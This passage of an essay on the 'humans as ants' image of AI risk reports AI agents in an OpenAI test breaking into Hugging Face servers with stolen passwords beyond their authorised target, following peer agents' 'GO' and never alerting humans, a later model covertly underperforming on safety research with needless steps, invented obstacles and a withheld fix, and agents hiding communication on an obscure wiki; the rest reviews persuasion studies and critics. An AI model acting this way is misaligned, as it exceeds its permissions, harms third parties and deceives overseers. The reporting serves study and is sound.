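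They were wrong about that, because OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. The agents could have submitted their flags and passed. Unlike the dam builder in Hawking's image, who gets a reservoir, they gained nothing from the attack. This is a problem for arguments that an AI would spare people because it had little to gain by harming them. An agent acts on what it thinks it will gain, and hundreds of these agents made the same mistake.

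### Scruples that rarely stopped anyone

Tegmark's dam builder knows about the anthill, and these agents likewise knew that they had no permission to attack Hugging Face, so telling them would not have helped. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

But some of these agents hesitated, which an agent that gave other parties no weight would have had no reason to do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that saw what the others were doing, called it "clearly unethical" and stayed out. Another, which had obtained the power to delete or restart the company's machines, decided on ethical grounds not to use it, although it went on using stolen passwords. A third suggested on the message board that they send a polite email to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering,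 meaning the manipulation of people to get into a system, even though the agents were by then using a hijacked computer.

The agents gave up little by keeping most of these scruples. Restarting machines wouldn't have helped with the test, and they had other ways to look for the data. They were like a builder who will give up 0.005 to keep a nest dry, but not 0.5. The few agents that walked away gave up more. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. One noted that the attack was outside the scope of its task, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

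It is also unclear whether the agents were concerned about people. Much of their hesitation was about scope and authorisation, and an agent can respect a rule without caring about anyone the rule protects. That kind of restraint ends when somebody appears to grant permission. OpenAI describes an agent that paused after writing that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm". When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first agent took this as authorisation and carried on.

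None of the agents alerted a human. METR searched all its records and found only three to six agents that considered doing so. One decided that reporting the exposed passwords wasn't its task.

The agents were much more considerate toward each other. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that the rest could learn from the result. One that still had a large budget at first objected to ending its run early, then agreed, writing "Sacrifice rational." The builder in the anthill image works alone, so the image doesn't cover this behavior. Goertzel came closer to describing it in 2001, when he guessed that AIs would find other AIs more interesting than people. OpenAI's simpler explanation is that it trains models to work in teams, and the habit probably spread to situations where they were supposed to work alone. Some of the volunteers also believed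 they had already ruined their own chances and had little to lose.

METR's findings about motives are less certain than those about actions. The records were far too long for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that carried out the attack. METR noticed that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and worried that its summaries were too charitable. METR checked only 10 to 30 records for whether agents understood that they were doing something unintended.

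### Worse work on safety research

OpenAI found almost the opposite problem in a later model, GPT-6 Astra, and described it on 4 November in the report *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Its researchers had noticed that when Astra worked on safety research, it added unnecessary steps, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes a project that made no progress for days until the researcher switched to another model.

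To test this, OpenAI wrote pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content but different names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research to make AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capability version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on both.

A model may have doubts about safety research because some of it looks bad out of context, such as training a model to evade monitoring in order to find the monitor's weaknesses. In one such experiment, Astra identified a code repair that might help the work but did not tell the researchers about it.

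OpenAI then recalculated the gap of 6 percentage points after removing different kinds of runs. The gap was 5 points without the runs in which Astra openly refused, and 4.7 points when OpenAI also removed those in which Astra's reasoning stated an intention to hold back secretly. It shrank to 0.75 points when OpenAI also removed every run containing even a brief ethical doubt.

Astra resembled an engineer who has misgivings about a dam and, instead of resigning, quietly does a bad job. Indifference doesn't explain its behavior, because an agent that gave no weight to anyone's welfare or to any ethical rule would have had no reason to treat the same code differently depending on its purpose. Malice also fits poorly, because a malicious agent would want to do damage, and OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research. The gap grew by half when OpenAI told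 the model to be careful, which suggests too much caution.

That engineer is dangerous too, because researchers who don't know that a model is holding back may conclude that a good method doesn't work. Giving the model more concern for others might not help, and could make the problem worse unless the model also learned to refuse openly.

The link with ethical doubts is a correlation, and OpenAI has not found the cause. The gap grew from almost nothing during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. In some tests, one of the automatic graders from that stage scored secretly reduced help above both an open refusal and a completed task. Astra might therefore have learned the behaviour because it was rewarded, without any concern for people. The behaviour was also rare in everyday use. Among OpenAI employees' safety-related requests, Astra explicitly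 decided to help less without saying so in 0.25% of cases, compared with 0.11% for ordinary capabilities research.

### An alarmed reading and a calmer one

Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, took the Astra result as a reason to back off. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes him as saying that this sort of surprise signals "that you have no idea what's going on in there". His complaint is closer to the worry in his earlier reply to Christiano that an AI might care about something slightly different from what we hoped. He was not accusing Astra of indifference.

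Mowshowitz also quotes a simpler explanation from Marcus Williams, a researcher at OpenAI, that the model finds these tasks "sketchy" but doesn't want to refuse outright. This makes Astra's motives less worrying, but not the consequences. Williams agreed that the behaviour could slow safety research in particular, and thought it showed how misalignment might become harder to detect as developers removed its more visible forms.

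A sceptic could also explain the break-in at Hugging Face without comparing the agents to builders. OpenAI gave them impossible tasks with the usual safeguards off, and they cheated, as AI systems have done for years. OpenAI recalls a program from a decade ago that was supposed to win a boat race but kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing. OpenAI later repeated the hacking test with ChatGPT's normal instructions and set-up, and found that these could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Even Hugging Face did not treat the attack as a reason to stop building AI. In Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that AI safety will be solved "in the open, collaboratively".

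Later results give the sceptic some support. According to Finance.ua's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra*, Astra never went beyond its permitted target in a test that OpenAI built after the break-in, while GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards went beyond its target in 48% of cases. So developers can reduce a fault once they know about it. But Astra also secretly did worse work on safety research, which the new test was not designed to detect.

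The sceptic's account also leaves out how much the agents understood. Unlike the boat program, which had no concept of a race, the agents in July could explain why they shouldn't attack Hugging Face, and most of them did it anyway. Thorstad may be right that language models understand people's intentions too well to make the crude mistakes of earlier systems, but that understanding did not prevent this attack.

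### How the cases came to light

OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach on 11 August, almost eight weeks after it happened, while reviewing other misbehaviour by its models. In another episode, outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Such a little-used site is easy to overlook, like the anthill. Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had used the wiki as a message board and that the company had kept quiet about this for weeks.

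These cases can't show how often agents behave this way. Some incidents have presumably gone unnoticed, but nobody publishes reports on agents that read only the statistics they were permitted to read. Even in the July test, only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched are known to have used the main message board.

The agents were also much weaker than the builder in the anthill image, whom the ants cannot stop. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and OpenAI later stopped the tests and locked away the model that had led the attack. Nobody knows whether the few agents that held back would still have done so if they had needed the servers badly and no one could have stopped them. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances.

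## How audiences and critics respond to the image

The break-in at Hugging Face gave campaigners a real event to describe in place of an analogy. In July 2026 the research firm Engagious played a script about AI risk to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned dials to show their reactions as they listened. The script cited warnings from Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In August the firm replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the break-in. Most participants had never heard it, many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

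The firm does not say how many people took part, and it changed other parts of the script too, so it is hard to know how much of the difference came from the true story. Participants also began to mention *2001*, *Terminator* and *I, Robot*, perhaps because the new script referred to Hollywood. Hawking had offered the dam as an alternative to films like these.

No published experiment seems to have tested the effect of the anthill image on its own. That would require giving two groups the same argument about an AI's goals and power, with the ants in only one version. Researchers have so far tested related arguments, or whole articles and talks.

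### The nearest experiments

AI Impacts asked about 570 Americans how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or substantially disempower it. Each person then read one argument, rated how compelling it was and estimated the probability again. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, AI Impacts calls the survey "small and scrappy", but it comes closest to the content of the anthill image.

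AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes two arguments that together contain most of the image. According to the "second species" argument, people dominate other animals because they think and coordinate better, so an AI with superior abilities would dominate people. According to the "competent non-aligned agents" argument, people will build highly capable AIs whose goals conflict with human welfare, and those AIs will control the future. The dam example combines the two. Each participant saw only one argument, and neither of these two mentions ants.

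In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate after reading, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average estimate rose by about 1.3%. The two arguments closest to the anthill did worse than three others, about people with too much power and different values, AI speeding up the invention of dangerous technologies, and events moving too fast for anyone to control. I would not rely on that ranking, because each of the eleven texts had only about 45 readers.

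One of the eleven texts was a decoy. AI Impacts introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute substantially to making music. It ranked third from the bottom at raising people's estimates but third from the top for being compelling, so people's ratings of how compelling an argument is may mean very little.

Objections had a bigger effect than arguments. Among 40 people who saw counterarguments listed under the argument, 21 lowered their estimate and 7 raised it. One objection to the second species argument is that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but haven't obviously dominated them. Hawking and Musk told their stories without anyone there to raise this objection, and the anthill image might be less persuasive in a debate.

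A pilot experiment by Wilson, described on the Effective Altruism Forum, is closer in form because its explainer was built on an analogy, AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's story of a child who inherits a company and has to hire an adult to run it. Unlike the ants, the child chooses the more capable party, but may choose badly. Participants spent an average of three minutes on the material, and 79% then said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks. But self-reports tend to overstate how much a text changes people's minds. When AI Impacts asked people for a number before and after reading, most gave the same number both times.

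The closest test of Yudkowsky's atoms sentence is an October 2025 survey of 403 Americans, which Travis M. describes in *Study Report* for the website Clearer Thinking. Participants rated their concern about sixteen problems with AI. About half read only a one-sentence definition of each problem, and the rest also read a longer description with examples. The longer description of superintelligence gives the example of an AI told to "make as much money as possible", which may have to take over every resource on the planet to do it.

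Across all sixteen problems, the longer descriptions raised concern by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. That average doesn't isolate the effect of the superintelligence text, but it gives some reason to doubt that hearing a good example would make people worry much more. Many participants may already have had settled views, since about three quarters claimed at least moderate knowledge of AI.

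### Headlines, articles and a lecture

The largest experiments used news headlines. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three studies with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others saw headlines about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third.

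Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested a common complaint that warnings like Hawking's distract people from harms AI is already doing. They found no consistent evidence of such distraction. In the second study, people who read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the result was borderline after correction for multiple tests and did not recur in the third study. Participants in every group thought bias, misinformation and job losses were more likely than catastrophe.

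The control group read nothing, so the headlines may have worked partly by bringing the subject to mind. The same applies to *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, which reports an experiment on 1,200 Americans by Johanna, an Oxford master's student. She gave three groups a fearful, a hopeful or a mixed article about AI risk, and a fourth group no article. In the control group, 2% called the risk to humanity's existence "extremely high", compared with 9% of those who read the fearful article.

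Readers found the frightening article less credible. Support for regulation was highest after the hopeful article, which described efforts to reduce the risk, but the differences between the three articles were not statistically significant. Johanna urges caution about her results because this was her first study of the kind. If she is right, the dam example on its own has a weakness as a call to action, because there is nothing the ants can do. Hawking followed it with a request to work on making AI beneficial, which most retellings leave out.

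A live event produced a larger change. In March 2026 Soares gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then answered questions from the audience and from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed surveys before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, if AI companies went largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, it rose by 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

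The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title, there was no comparison group, and the speaker helped write the study. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience may also have felt pressure to agree. Even so, the talk and discussion lasted about an hour and moved the average by only six points, so one sentence about ants seems unlikely to do much more.

How much opinions change also depends on the question asked. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 of their 815 participants a packet of articles about the dangers of AI. These readers came to think worse of AI's effect on society and to trust safety testing less. But the result was inconclusive for the question closest to the anthill image, whether people might lose control of AI.

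The other participants read neutral explainers about language models or recommendation systems. Some versions used human-like language, such as "how they think", and others used phrases like "the mechanisms behind them" instead. The wording made almost no difference to people's views, at least after a single reading. Yudkowsky may be right that people picture AIs as human, but avoiding human-like language doesn't seem to change what they conclude.

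### Beasts and viruses

Psychologists have studied metaphors for crime more closely than metaphors for AI. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) reported five experiments in which even a one-word metaphor influenced how people wanted to solve social problems. Readers who saw crime described as a beast were more likely to want extra police, while those who saw it described as a virus were more likely to want social reform. They did not realise the metaphor had influenced them.

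Other researchers have had trouble finding the effect. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, ran four experiments and found that the choice of metaphor made no difference. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever metaphor the text used. If people respond to writing about AI risk in the same way, an article about the danger could raise concern whether or not it used the anthill image.

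The original researchers then ran two more experiments. *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015) reports that public opinion about crime had shifted in the meantime, but the metaphors still influenced it. FORRT's catalogue of replications also lists a successful German repeat from 2016 in its entry *Metaphors We Think With*. So single metaphors probably sway people under some conditions, but the effect is fragile enough that four experiments in a row can fail to detect it.

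The crime experiments are only loosely comparable to the AI case. Everyone in them already accepted that crime was a problem, and the metaphor only nudged them toward one remedy or another. The anthill image is meant to convince people that there is a problem at all, which seems harder. But Hawking's version is a short argument with a goal and a reason for the harm, so it gives readers more information than a single word does.

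Researchers looking for an effect of the image may therefore do best to test which remedies people prefer. An experiment could give one group Hawking's full example and another only the remark that we would be like ants, then ask both groups whether they prefer research on AI's goals or a ban. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, who collected 55 analogies for AI in a review of metaphors in policy, argues that the choice of analogy can influence how lawmakers regulate a technology. *From tools to thieves* (2025) instead collects metaphors from members of the public. These can show how people already feel about AI, but not whether someone else's metaphor would change their minds.

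### What communicators chose

A 2022 contest paid for arguments for AI safety that were a sentence or a paragraph long. One set of suggestions reused the line from Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter about natural selection not hating you, so somebody who cared about the subject still thought the wording would work. It may, but a contest is better at finding lines that please people who are already worried than lines that persuade strangers.

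In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). Participants saw four messages at a time and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best. Those about existential risk came last overall, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth out of six themes.

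Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. One of their examples is being taken apart by swarms of tiny machines, which is more or less what the atoms sentence describes. They admit that nobody has tested this explanation for AI. If it is right, people should engage more with the anthill image than with the atoms sentence, because anthills are familiar. But people are used to being the large animal standing over the anthill, so they have to imagine themselves as the ants before the story frightens them.

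The ranking is also limited evidence of what people believe. A message can finish last and still persuade people, and someone can be quite sure that AI is dangerous without wanting to sign anything. Conversely, Engagious found that its participants supported six specific regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

Specialists may not know the argument behind the image either. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will seek the same things, such as resources. An academic quoted in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said the "wonderful stories" in Tegmark's and Bostrom's books make the danger easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there.

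### What the polls count

Many Americans worry about the danger Hawking warned of. In a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026, which Our World in Data described that November, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Fewer think of it unprompted. For *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, the Existential Risk Observatory asked 300 people to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century, and counted those who named AI. In the group's update, the share was 34%.

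None of this can be credited to the anthill image. Pollsters did not ask people where their worry came from, and in the same years respondents had used ChatGPT, watched the films, heard executives' warnings and perhaps read about AI agents breaking into companies. The Observatory also accepts "robots" or "computers" as an answer, so it counts people who expect a robot attack like the one in the Terminator films as aware of the risk, along with people who fully understood Hawking's point.

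Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* followed up a survey in which 59% of Americans agreed with a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Many of those who disagreed thought other threats were more urgent. Another 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, 8.8% thought it would stay under our control, and 5% thought it couldn't do harm because it wasn't sentient, sophisticated or autonomous enough.

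The anthill image is a poor answer to all of these objections. It was meant for people who think an AI would have to hate us to kill us. Someone who expects humans to keep control of AI will deny that we are in the ants' position, and needs to hear why control might fail.

### Fences for a Tyrannosaurus

Newport denies it too. He complains that Yudkowsky, in his interview with Klein, went straight to what a superintelligence would do to us without explaining how anyone would build one. Newport compares this to an hour-long bioethics conference talk on the best fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus, which the audience would interrupt to ask why the speaker expected a dinosaur.

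Newport is right that the image takes the builder's power for granted. This assumption is especially easy to miss in the skyscraper version, which begins "When we build a skyscraper". People do build skyscrapers, so a listener can easily forget that the other half of the comparison is hypothetical. Newport thinks the community around Yudkowsky made the same mistake, and went from asking what would happen *if* superintelligence arrived to asking what would happen *when* it did.

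A safety researcher who commented on Newport's post doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence, but thinks it might well arrive within 20 years by some other route. He wrote that if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions on cloning a Tyrannosaurus, and the sceptics among them merely thought it would take 15 years instead of 5, people should certainly be giving talks about fences. We plan for retirement and climate change over longer periods than that, without proof of what will happen.

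I think the reply justifies discussing the subject, though it doesn't show that superintelligence is coming. Newport's evidence is also out of date. In 2025 he wrote that the best coding models struggled to produce programs much beyond basic demonstrations, but AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Superintelligence is still hypothetical, but it is no longer reasonable to dismiss it on the grounds that AI can barely program.

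### An old plot

In a 2026 essay in the magazine Persuasion replying to Miotti's call for a ban, a veteran of the computer industry treats the whole scenario as "a persistent trope of science fiction". The writer disputes three assumptions: that we can measure intelligence and compare it between people and machines, that AI will improve itself without limit, and that it will develop its own goals and decide humanity is a nuisance.

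The third assumption comes from the films. Hawking's builder does not consider the ants a nuisance, and its goal need not arise spontaneously, since somebody may have ordered the dam. The essay therefore rebuts a version of the danger that Hawking had already rejected. Its criticism is fair when applied to some of the retellings, however, especially those in which the machine develops a will of its own.

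The anthill image also does not depend on a single scale of intelligence. The essay compares intelligence to beauty, as a matter of judgement, and describes it as coming in many kinds. That may be so, but the ants drown if the builder is good at the particular things that flooding a valley requires. The point about limits is stronger, because real processes usually level off. But they need not level off at the human level, and an AI that stopped improving well above it could still build the dam.

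The essay's best argument is that blocking AI could leave us exposed to other disasters, since AI might help to develop vaccines or deflect an asteroid. Yudkowsky made the same point in 2006, in a chapter with "Positive and Negative" in its title. The anthill image leaves out any benefit to those at risk, because the ants get no electricity from the dam. It therefore can't help anyone decide whether a risk is worth taking, and the essay is right that we should consider the benefits too.

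### Whose picture of a superior mind?

The news site Common Dreams published a more unusual criticism in 2026. Its author lists HAL, Skynet, the machines of *The Matrix* and other ruthless computers, and asks why we always imagine a superior mind as ruthless. The author argues that we have copied the institutions that already run the world, and calls the machine we fear "the boardroom with the clock speed turned up". As an example, the author cites the people who administered famines in Ireland and Bengal while grain left for Britain, describing them as intelligent, systematic and indifferent to the lives lost.

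The essay doesn't mention anthills, but its criticism fits the dam even better than the films, because Skynet is at least a machine, while Hawking's builder is a person in charge of an energy project. We find the story plausible because we have met people like him, but someone with different values, such as a monk, might be more likely to spare the ants.

Omohundro's chess robot is the natural reply, since we can see why it would want computers and money without modeling it on a corporation. Yudkowsky's example of natural selection shows that indifference was destroying living things long before capitalism. The essay's author doesn't really dispute this and concedes that nothing guarantees machines will be generous, but complains that we can hardly imagine one that is.

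That is a fair complaint about the anthill image, which has only one kind of builder. Germany's ant wardens are also human, and a story about them would be just as realistic, though less alarming. The essay's question about who owns the project is also fair. In retellings, "we" are building the dam or the road, but a small number of companies are building the most powerful AI, and their owners and managers can be identified. The author thinks a machine that faithfully served those owners could be the catastrophe. Research that only made AI more obedient would not prevent that outcome.
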